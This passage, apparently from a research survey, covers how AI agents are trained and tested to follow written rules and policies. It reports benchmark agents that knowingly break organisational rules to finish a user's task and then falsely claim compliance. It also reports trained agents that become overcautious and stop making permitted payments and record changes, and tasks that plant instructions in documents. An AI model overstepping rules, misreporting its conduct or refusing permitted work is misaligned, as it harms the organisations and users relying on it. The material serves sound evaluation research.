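A developer can also translate a rule set into a logic program once, instead of once per case. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program for each policy, a second model extracted the facts of each case, and a solver applied the rules. With GPT-OSS-120B extracting the facts, accuracy on 300 baggage cases rose from 38% to 100%. On income tax, all four models tested reached exactly 31%, up from 10% or less, which suggests that gaps in the shared program limited accuracy. The method did not consistently improve accuracy on simple workplace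 rules, where the difficulty is in making judgments such as whether conduct is unsafe.

### Training a guard

Calculating a tax bill tests whether a model can read rules. When an agent works in an office, developers also need a way to detect that it is about to break a rule. They often use a guard, a separate model that reads the rules and judges each proposed action.

The training methods for guards differ mainly in where the labelled cases come from. The developers of PolicyGuard-4B used records of web agents, including unfinished ones, paired with policies. Feng and colleagues generated records from templates to train their guard to spot duties that an agent had left undone. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built cases by running agents in simulated businesses:

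1. A program fills in a rule template, turning "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" into "Each transfer must not exceed $500".
2. One language model writes a user request that should lead to a breach, or to compliant conduct.
3. A second model, which hasn't seen the rules, proposes a tool call in response.
4. The system runs the call in a sandbox, and the model that proposed it, now shown the rules, labels it from the result. A program checks the rule separately, and the system discards cases the program can't decide.
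5. Fine-tuning updates the guard on equal numbers of breaches and compliant calls. The guard sees only what it would know before the call ran.

The researchers repeated this for ten rounds, adding new ways of tempting the agent to break the rules. The training cases came from 698 scenarios and the tests from 254 others. Every breach in the tests used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a guard couldn't succeed by memorising a list of banned tools.

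| System | Breaches let through | Compliant requests blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the rules in its prompt, no guard | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-14B as guard | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| The same guard after ten rounds | 8.2% | 7.5% |

These figures cover the 187 test scenarios most similar to the training ones. The other 67 came from groups absent from training. The trained guard let 7.9% of breaches through on those, so the gain carried over to unfamiliar businesses.

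It is less clear whether this carries over to unfamiliar rules. Both groups of tests and the training cases used the same ten rule templates, such as limits on amounts and requirements for a second approval. Shang and colleagues accept that this doesn't establish transfer to new types of policy, and their outside tests gave mixed results. On PolicyGuardBench, the guard missed 9.93% of breaches both before and after training. On VIOLA, a benchmark of multi-agent systems, the share of breaches it missed fell from 27.1% to 18.8%, but it wrongly blocked something in 12 of the 18 compliant records, one more than before. In a small trial with simulated tools, missed breaches fell from 20.0% to 2.2%, while wrongful blocks rose by 13 percentage points. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the guard blocking more readily.

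Each breach in this dataset is determined by a single tool call, so the guard never had to track duties created by earlier breaches or detect that nobody had fulfilled them.

### Training the agent itself

A guard does not change how the agent tends to act. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used the results of a rule-checking program to train the agent as well. The agent, Qwen3-8B, worked on simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which some documents contained planted instructions, such as to send money to a stranger. The program replayed each trace and marked every call that broke a written rule.

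Yu compared several ways of using these verdicts:

| Training | Traces with a breach |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Imitating successful traces | 30.8% |
| Imitating successful, compliant traces | 28.8% |
| The same, plus preference training against failures without a breach | 31.9% |
| The same, plus preference training against any failures (55% with a breach) | 20.2% |
| The same, plus preference training against breaches | 10.3% |

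Removing breaches from the examples the model imitated made little difference, since most successful traces were already compliant. Showing the model breaches as examples to avoid reduced the breach rate substantially, to 17.3% with as few as 28 pairs.

In the clearest test of transfer, Yu trained the model on banking and travel tasks and tested it on office tasks, which had their own rule set. Breaches fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% of a model trained on all three. But most of the improvement came from two travel tools that also appeared in the office tasks. For the file-deletion tool, which the model hadn't trained on, the share of traces with a breach rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The model seems to have learned a rule that several of the rule sets share, not to act on people or items the user hadn't named. There is little sign that it learned to read rules in general.

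It also learned to avoid some tools even when the rules allowed them. Permitted uses of the payment tool fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 traces, and success on travel tasks that required changing a record fell from 64.3% to zero. In a related experiment on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a model trained on preferences changed no bookings in 60 conversations but still passed 31.7% of them, because some tasks require no change. Yu concludes that a tool has to appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts, or else the training data fits a ban on the tool as well as it fits the rule. Even that wasn't always enough, since the travel agent stopped creating calendar events although the pool of training traces contained 25 legitimate uses.

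Obeying prohibitions and doing the job are separate skills in other tests too. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on customer-relations work in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of trials but met all the task's requirements in only 66.8%.

### Misreading a rule and disregarding it

A model may break a rule because it misunderstood it, or because it understood the rule but had a reason to break it. DeonticBench mostly measures misunderstanding, because a model gains nothing by getting a tax bill wrong. *PolicyKG* (2026) does too. In that paper, a language model given no worked examples correctly identified the type of norm in 86.9% of sentences from an institution's policies.

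In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) placed 12 open models in simulated workplaces, in 97 scenarios where the agent could finish the user's task only by breaking a rule. In one, a payment needed a second signature, but everyone who could sign was away. To comply, the agent had to do what the rules allowed, then stop and report. The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In half of these runs, the researchers also told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and they sent it back to work up to six times.

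| Where the rule appeared | Breaches without persistence | Breaches with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the persistent agents' breaches of document rules, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues had a language model examine 98 of these breaches, and in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents usually cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

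This is good evidence of disregard, though it doesn't rule out misreading. When the user stated the rule, the instructions also identified the items it covered, whereas an agent that found the rule in a document had to combine it with facts from another screen, such as the missing signature. Some agents may have copied out the rule correctly and still failed to see that it applied. In many breaches, agents also used an emergency procedure whose conditions the case didn't meet, which resembles the misapplied exceptions in SafePyramid. But one published run is hard to explain as a misreading. Gemma 4 12B noted that the emergency route was for resending payments a bank had returned, used it anyway for a payment that lacked a signature, and reported that it had followed the documentation.

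The models also differed in how often they broke rules. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. The study included no proprietary models.

A model that interprets a rule correctly but still breaks it needs training on tasks that it could finish by breaking the rule, with each violation counted as a failure. More practice at reading rules won't help it.

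### Why repair duties are missing from the data

If every demonstration shows an employee leaving her laptop at work, none of them shows her reporting that she took it. Adding more compliant demonstrations doesn't help, because rule 3 doesn't come into force in any of them.

Mixed data could still contain few useful cases. Suppose 1 trace in 100 has a breach, and 1 in 100 of those also breaks the repair duty. Then 100,000 traces contain 1,000 in which a repair is due. The agent carries it out in 990 of these, so only 10 show what should happen when it doesn't.

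The first of these rates is plausible for carefully filtered data. In Yu's airline experiments, 1 of 152 successful traces had a breach with a program blocking forbidden calls, and 10 of 189 did without it. In the simulated banking, travel and office tasks, the figure was 71 of 570, or 45 after removing the cases where the checker had wrongly refused what the user asked for. With those cases removed, the rates range from roughly 1% to 8%, so 100,000 such traces would contain about 700 to 8,000 breaches.

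The second rate looks far too low, at least for weaker models under pressure. Lee and colleagues classified what agents reported after 178 breaches. The agents disclosed the breach in 67 cases, sometimes with a justification, and falsely reported compliance in 60. In most of the rest, they described what they had done without calling it a violation. If a rule like rule 3 had required disclosure, they would have broken it 62% of the time, so good repairs would be less common than failures to report. The sample isn't representative, because it includes only tasks where the agent broke the rule with persistence and obeyed it without persistence.

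Unfiltered traces may therefore contain many breaches, but the training methods discard what comes after them. Yu's imitation data excluded every trace with a breach. The preference data included breaches but cut each trace off right after the forbidden call, so the model never saw what it should have done next. Cutting there helped to prevent breaches, since the breach rate in a matched comparison was 9.2% with this cut and 16.9% with a random one. Training a model to repair breaches would need a second set of examples that start just after the forbidden call.

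Trainers can create such examples deliberately. For their benchmark, Feng and colleagues ran agents to produce 5,684 usable records, had engineers check the candidates, and kept only 240. This process was too slow for producing training data, so they instead decided which duties an agent should leave undone and then had a language model write a record to fit. The same approach should work for repairs. A trainer could start the agent just after a breach, with the laptop already out of the building, and check whether it files the report. None of the studies discussed here has tried this. Yu's agent learned one simple kind of caution from a few dozen examples, but repair duties differ between handbooks, so a rule-following agent would probably need examples from many rule sets.

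### Values, reasons and other people's rules

The leading developers also train models on their own written guidance, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic made values and reasons a larger part of it. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why its model should behave in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that the company sets.

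An office handbook ranks below these documents. A model trained on reasons may treat the handbook's rules as evidence of what the employer wants, which should help where the handbook doesn't cover a case or is badly worded. It could hurt where a rule is deliberate but looks odd, such as a requirement to take laptops home every night, because the model might reinterpret the rule to fit its own idea of the purpose. Intent is also ambiguous when several people are involved. The agents in Unfinished-Bench usually justified breaking a rule by citing the user's goal, although the organisation that wrote the rule had intentions too. None of those agents was an Anthropic model, and the two from OpenAI date from 2025, before the new guidance, so their behaviour doesn't show how either document affects a model.

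Neither company promises to make its models obey every rule set. If a handbook told an assistant to deceive customers about a safety defect, the model would have grounds to refuse under both documents. An examiner could test whether the model understood the rule by asking what the handbook requires, since a refusal to follow the rule doesn't show that the model misunderstood it.

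## Building an evaluation set that covers the rule structures

A trainer who creates examples of exceptions, repairs and conflicts also needs to test which of these structures the model has learned. Real policies contain them in whatever proportions the drafters used, so a model may score well on those policies mostly by handling plain prohibitions. Logicians have collected examples of the difficult structures for decades, and a tester can start with those.

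### From puzzles to a grid

Parent and van der Torre bring together seven standard examples. Five are the command to honour your father or mother, the gentle murder, Chisholm's Jones, the cottage regulations, and the order puzzle of the cardinal, bishop and priest. The sixth, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's disarmament paradox, concerns reasoning by cases. A country ought to disarm if there will be a war, and ought to disarm if there won't, so it seems that it ought to disarm either way. But if peace requires it to be armed, it ought to be armed. Logicians still disagree about the seventh, a circular chain of dinner invitations.

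Parent and van der Torre also list 22 inference patterns, and a tester can use each one as a template. Under violation detection, a duty still applies after someone breaks it, so a driver who is speeding still has to obey the limit. Another pattern is reinstatement. For example, you must not take a child's bicycle from the street, but if a neighbour collapses, you must take it and go for help. If you don't go for help, the ban applies again. An office version might ban staff from taking laptops out of the building, but require them to carry the laptops out during a fire and hand them to a warden. An employee who carries hers out but doesn't hand it over can't rely on the exception.

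The catalogue leaves out permissions, constitutive norms and time, for which the literature has few standard examples. A test of rule-followers needs to cover all three. The grid below therefore has seven factors with three levels each and shows which tests of language models come closest to covering them. "Missing" means no test discussed here scores the structure separately.

| Factor | Levels | Nearest existing tests | Missing |
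|---|---|---|---|
| Type of main norm | Duty; ban; permission | Ozeki and colleagues' single sentences | Permissions that override a ban, apart from exceptions |
| Exception depth | None; one; an exception to an exception | SafePyramid | The second layer |
| Repair depth | None; one repair; a further repair if the first fails | Feng and colleagues' unfulfilled duties | Both kinds of repair |
| Conflict | None; settled by a ranking; unsettled | Unfinished-Bench, which sets a user's goal against a rule | Rule against rule |
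| Timing | None; a deadline; a whole period | SOPBench and MANTRA, which test the order of actions | Deadlines and periods |
| Who bears the duty | The agent; someone else; a second party after a breach | SafePyramid, which judges another chatbot | Duties that pass to a second party |
| Defined terms | None; one definition; definitions that use each other | SafePyramid, DeonticBench | New names with an unchanged structure |

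*SOPBench* and *MANTRA* test agents that use software tools. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 167 tools in seven areas of customer service and over 900 test cases, which a program scores. Its rules are conditions that the agent must verify before acting. The first version of the paper, *AgentOrca* (2025), sorts the combinations of conditions into four types: a single condition, several that must all hold, several of which at least one must hold, and several that the agent must check in order.

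The researchers create cases by varying which conditions hold. For example, a licensing assistant may schedule a driving test only if the user is old enough, is eligible and has asked for a valid time slot. The assistant should book the test in a case where all three conditions hold, and refuse in a case where only the time slot is invalid.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best, while other strong models passed 30–50% of the cases. None of the four types of condition can express a conflict between two rules or a duty that arises from a breach, so even a perfect score would leave much of the grid untested. *SOP-Bench* (2025) has a nearly identical name but is a separate benchmark from Amazon, for which experts wrote industrial procedures by hand.

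### Five steps from rules to test items

A tester can fill the empty cells as follows:

1. Choose a combination of levels from the grid and have a program generate formal rules that fit it.
2. Give a solver the rules and the possible facts, and let it compute the verdicts.
3. Write the rules in ordinary words, then again with invented terms.
4. Select pairs of cases that differ in one fact. Include some pairs where that fact changes the verdict and some where it doesn't.
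5. Have people check the wording and solve a sample of the items without seeing the answers.

First, a program should record which structures each rule set contains. *A Petri Net-Based Notation for Normative Modeling* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2018) suggests a simple way to recognise two of them. A rule states a contrary-to-duty obligation if its condition is a violation of another rule, and an exception if its conclusion negates the other rule's conclusion. One of the paper's examples meets both descriptions: a child must not cross the road, but a child who is already crossing must finish. As with the rule on white fences, the program should check the condition first.

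For the second step, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) encode six kinds of obligation in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, including those with exceptions and those that arise after a breach. Like Gupta and colleagues, they use answer set programming, but they express norms as weak constraints, which a situation may break with a penalty. The solver searches for the situations with the lowest penalty, giving priority to the most important norms. When an exception applies, there is no penalty.

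Hatschka and colleagues' encoding rejects any situation in which the agent doesn't do an obligatory act, so once an inland cottage has a fence, the solver no longer lists "no fence" among the duties. The breach shows up only as a cost. Under their general scheme, an inland cottage with a white fence breaks one norm constraint, one with a brown fence breaks two, and a seaside cottage breaks none. The tester should take the verdict from these costs, not from the list of duties. A duty that gave way to a more important one also leaves a cost, though, so the tester needs to decide whether that counts as a violation.

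The third step separates a model's ability to read rules from its familiarity with them. "Staff must not take a company laptop out of the building" might become "No warden may carry a brell past the outer arch", with every exception and deadline unchanged. If only the names differ, which is not the case in SafePyramid, the formal rules and the answer key stay the same, and any difference in scores comes from the wording. A third version could use ordinary words for an unusual rule, such as an order to take laptops home every night.

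Parent and van der Torre's version of the cottage regulations provides a pair of cases for the fourth step. A cottage must have no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage with a dog must have a white fence. A white fence breaks the first rule if there is no dog, but not if there is one. The model gets credit only if it judges both cases correctly, as in Andrieu and Sileo's test of modal logic. Random guessing between two answers gets half of single cases right but only a quarter of pairs, and a model that ignores the dog gets no pairs right.

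Pairs in which the verdict stays the same are useful controls. If the owner has a cat instead of no pet, the first rule still applies. A model that changes its answer has probably reacted to a word that resembles the exception, as GPT-5.5 often did in SafePyramid.

People still need to check the items because the solver processes only the formal rules. It can't detect that "any fence must be white" is ambiguous in English, or that a story accidentally mentions a second fence. If the checkers solve the items without the answer key, their results also provide a human score, which SafePyramid lacks.

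### Items on which logicians disagree

Some examples have answers that nearly everyone accepts. According to Parent and van der Torre, there is a consensus that the gentle murder and Chisholm's story are consistent, so a model that declares either of them a contradiction is wrong. There is no such consensus on David Makinson's Möbius strip, the circular chain of invitations:

- If Alice is invited, Bob should be.
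- If Bob is invited, Carol should be.
- If Carol is invited, Alice should not be.

Alice has an invitation. On one reading, the host should invite Bob and Carol, but it does not follow that the host has a duty to exclude Alice. On another, the case is a dilemma with three acceptable outcomes: a duty to invite Bob and Carol, a duty to invite only Bob, or no duty to invite either. Reinstatement is also controversial. Van der Torre and Tan argue that it holds for some kinds of obligation but not others, such as obligations under uncertainty.

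When respected logics disagree about an item, a tester should label it contested and store every answer that one of them supports. Otherwise the score measures whether the model's answers match the tester's preferred logic. The item about a brown fence at a seaside cottage should also be labeled contested, although Hatschka and colleagues decided that the fence need not be white.

The tester can also turn a contested item into a settled one by adding a sentence to the rules, such as "The rule on colour applies only to fences that these regulations forbid." This makes a different kind of pair, in which the facts stay the same and the rule set changes. The model should say the brown fence is allowed when the rules include this sentence, but when they don't, the best response is to point out the ambiguity or ask whoever maintains the rules.

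### Sixteen cases under the Privacy Act

Governatori's invented Privacy Act is small enough to test every case. The verdict depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether a company has a court order, collects personal information, destroys that information unread, and collects medical information. Of the 2⁴ = 16 possible cases, 10 are compliant, one is weakly compliant and five are not compliant.

In four of the 16 cases, the company destroys personal information that it never collected. A realistic test would omit these, leaving seven compliant cases, one weakly compliant and four not compliant. But the full set makes the arithmetic simpler, and the same problems appear in both sets.

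If a test passes compliant and weakly compliant conduct and fails everything else, a model that always answers "pass" gets 11 cases right, and a model that looks only for a court order gets 13.

Two models with more interesting faults each score 15. The first treats compensation as permission. If the company destroys the personal information, the model classifies the collection as permitted, which would also permit the company to collect medical information. This model errs only when a company without a court order collects both kinds of information and destroys the personal information. The second model ignores compensation, so it errs only when a company without a court order collects personal information alone and destroys it unread.

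Both models score 94%, although one excuses illegal conduct and the other condemns conduct for which the Act provides a defence. Pairs distinguish them. The 16 cases form 32 pairs that differ in one fact, and in 10 of these the fact changes the pass-fail verdict:

| Fact that differs | Pairs where the verdict changes | Both cases right: compensation as permission | Both cases right: compensation ignored |
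|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Medical information collected | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Personal information collected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal information destroyed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The totals are still equal, but the rows differ. The second model fails the only pair that depends on destroying the data. The first model passes that pair, and its errors appear where the Act's third section depends on the first. A tester should report a score for each structure as well as the overall score. Asking for all three verdicts also helps, because the first model then makes two errors instead of one if it calls repaired conduct fully compliant.

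One pair is far too few to measure a failure rate, so each structure needs many rule sets of the same form. With 20 independent items, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and with 100 items the margin is about 10.

### Coverage criteria

Software testers use coverage criteria to decide whether they have tested enough of a program. For a rule set, a natural minimum is that every rule should be decisive at least once, meaning that deleting it would change the verdict in at least one test case. Three cases achieve this for the Privacy Act:

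| Case | Pass or fail | Decisive parts of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| No order, collects only medical information | Fail | The bans on collecting personal and medical information |
| No order, collects only personal information and destroys it unread | Pass | The defence |
| Court order, collects both kinds | Pass | The exceptions to both bans |

The model that mistakes compensation for permission gets all three right. Every rule has affected an answer once, but the test never combines the defence with the exception for medical information, and this model gets that combination wrong.

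Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, apply a related idea to groups of agents that share work. Their program lists the agents in the group, the tools each agent may or may not use, and which agents can hand work to which others. A language model then writes requests meant to test each item. In one airline example, the agent that receives customers may not change seats itself, so the request is meant to tempt it to do so. A restriction counts as tested only if the record shows that the agent refused, was blocked or made the forbidden call, not merely that the call is absent.

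Across ten systems, the generated requests exercised 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers. The agents broke 23 of 248 restrictions. Ordinary tests of rule-following often count a ban as obeyed even when the agent had no reason to break it. This criterion would exclude such cases, but it doesn't show whether the agents used their tools correctly, and it doesn't cover exceptions or repair duties.

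A stricter criterion is to include every combination of values for every pair of facts, or every set of three. With four yes-or-no facts, eight cases can cover every combination of three, for example the eight with an even number of "yes" answers. The first model would get all eight right, because its only error depends on all four facts at once and occurs in a case with three "yes" answers and one "no".

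Such errors also occur in ordinary software. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) cites analyses in which most failures came from combinations of at most four to six inputs. For a small rule set, testing every combination of facts is therefore safest. Ten yes-or-no facts give only 1,024 cases, and a solver can label them all.

Combining the structures in the grid costs more, because each combination needs a rule set that people have to check. Six factors with three levels give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and all seven give 2,187. Testers can reduce this number with a covering array, a table in which, as NIST, the US standards institute, explains, every pair of columns contains every combination of their values. Nine rule sets are enough for four of the factors:

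| Rule set | Exception depth | Repair depth | Conflict | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Ranked | Period |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Unsettled | Deadline |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Ranked | Deadline |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Unsettled | None |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | None | Period |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | Unsettled | Period |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | None | Deadline |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | Ranked | None |

Any two columns contain all nine possible pairs. For example, a single repair appears once with each kind of conflict, in rule sets 2, 5 and 8. At least nine rows are needed, since two factors with three levels each have nine combinations.

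The smallest possible table for six factors has exactly 12 rows, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives the same number for seven. Twelve rule sets could therefore cover every pair of levels in the grid if every combination made sense, but some don't. Nobody can violate a permission, for instance, so a rule set that contains only permissions can't have a repair duty. The tester has to exclude such combinations, which may change the number of rows needed.

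For six factors, covering every combination of three levels takes at least 33 rule sets, according to Hiess and Kampel. This is still manageable, and it would include combinations such as a repair duty with a deadline and an exception. Covering pairs is a reasonable start, since most of these structures have no separate test. But sets of these sizes guarantee only that each combination appears at least once. Measuring how often a model fails on a combination requires several rule sets for each row.

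### MANTRA

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, automated much of this work for agents that follow long manuals. Their system, published in May 2026, builds test tasks as follows:

1. A language model reads part of a manual and writes a task, such as supplying an employee with a monitor that is in stock.
2. It writes checks on the agent's tool calls. Here, the agent must check the inventory and must not create a purchase order.
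3. Separately, it writes a "world model", a formal description of what each tool requires and what it changes.
4. A solver searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model disagree.
5. A language model proposes repairs, and the solver tries again, for up to five rounds.

Two versions written separately are less likely to contain the same mistake, although GPT-5.4 wrote both. Anand and colleagues inspected every task that passed the solver and found none in which both versions contained the same invented rule. They removed 12 of the 297 tasks for other faults, such as checks that required an exact string, and kept 285 in six domains.

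The finished benchmark leaves out most of the 703 tasks the system originally generated. The researchers discarded the tasks with remaining disagreements rather than resolving them by hand. They report that these disagreements came mainly from ambiguities in the manuals. The benchmark's rules are therefore probably clearer than those in the manuals, and it provides little information about how agents handle ambiguity. Keeping some of the discarded tasks and labelling them as contested would have preserved this information.

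Six models attempted each task five times. They were mostly small or open models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4, and none came close to full compliance. The smaller of the two Qwen models passed between 28.1% and 54.9% of attempts, depending on the domain. The paper's tables are inconsistent about how many tasks each domain has, so it isn't clear which domain some of the scores are for.

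The individual checks are more informative than the overall scores. Anand and colleagues sorted all 10,895 failed checks by cause:

| Cause | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that another call had to precede or follow | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
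| The agent took none of several acceptable actions | 1% |

Agents failed mostly by skipping steps, often simple lookups such as checking the stock. In one task, a customer asked to exchange an item in an order that could no longer be changed. The larger Qwen model looked up the relevant records and correctly changed nothing. Two smaller models tried to change the order immediately and failed all five attempts. The benchmark therefore mostly measured whether agents gathered the facts before acting, and an agent that understood every exception in the manual might still apply the wrong one because it skipped a lookup.

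Agents also failed 224 checks by transferring customers to a human too early. Those checks assumed that the manual settled the matter. In a test whose rules have gaps and unresolved conflicts, transferring the customer would sometimes be correct.

### What MANTRA's checks can't express

MANTRA's checks can require a call, forbid one, accept any of several calls, or require two calls in a particular order. They can also express a simple repair duty, such as requiring an agent that emails a customer file to notify someone afterwards. A second check could forbid the email itself. Together, the two results would distinguish full compliance, a repaired breach and an unrepaired one. But a task passes only if every check passes, so the task's overall score treats repaired and unrepaired breaches alike.

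Other structures are beyond the language of the checks:

- **Clock time.** A check can require a report after the laptop leaves, but not by noon on Monday.
- **Periods.** No set of checks can forbid unlocking a laptop between closing and opening time while allowing it before and after. Each check compares only two calls. Closing followed by unlocking is allowed if opening comes between them, and unlocking followed by opening is allowed if closing comes later than the unlocking. No single comparison identifies the forbidden order.
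- **Other people's duties.** The trace contains only the agent's own calls, so a check can't determine whether a manager met an obligation.
- **Permissions.** An optional act produces no check, so a task can't reveal that an agent wrongly believes the act is forbidden unless the task requires it.

Exceptions are only partly covered. The manual may contain them, but the system works out the facts of each task before it writes the checks, so a check requires or forbids a particular call without recording which exception led to that result. To score exceptions separately, a tester would have to store this information with the task.

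### Judging a case and acting in one

A tester can use the same formal rules in two kinds of test. In a verdict test, the model reads a finished case and judges whether the conduct complied, and the solver's verdict serves as the answer key. In a conduct test, an agent does a job under the rules, and the solver can score the agent's trace.

Comparing the two tests' results helps to locate the fault. If a model wrongly judges that a colleague's message counts as approval and then takes the laptop, it has probably misread the rule. If it judges correctly but takes the laptop anyway, it has probably disregarded the rule. The tester should run the two tests in separate conversations, since asking about the rule first might remind the model to follow it.

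Each conduct test needs a legitimate task to complete, because an agent that does nothing obeys every prohibition. The agent must also be able to find the relevant facts with its tools, because it can't be expected to apply an exception it had no way to discover. SOPBench checks three things in each run: whether the agent acted when a condition failed, whether the final database is correct, and whether the agent made the necessary lookups first. The third check catches an agent that correctly refuses a request for a driving test but only guessed.

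There may also be several ways to comply. If the rules let an employee store her laptop in a locker or a safe, a test that accepts only the safe would wrongly fail an agent that chose the locker. Scoring the trace against the rules avoids this fault. Cao found a different form of it in τ²-bench.

For repair duties, the conduct test has to begin after the breach, as the training examples for repairs do. The tester could run the same situation twice, once while the agent can still report before the deadline and once after the deadline has passed, and compare what the agent does. Each test also needs repeated runs, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it on another attempt. In MANTRA, Gemma 4 passed 28.8% of attempts in its weakest domain but completed only 10.5% of the tasks there correctly all five times.
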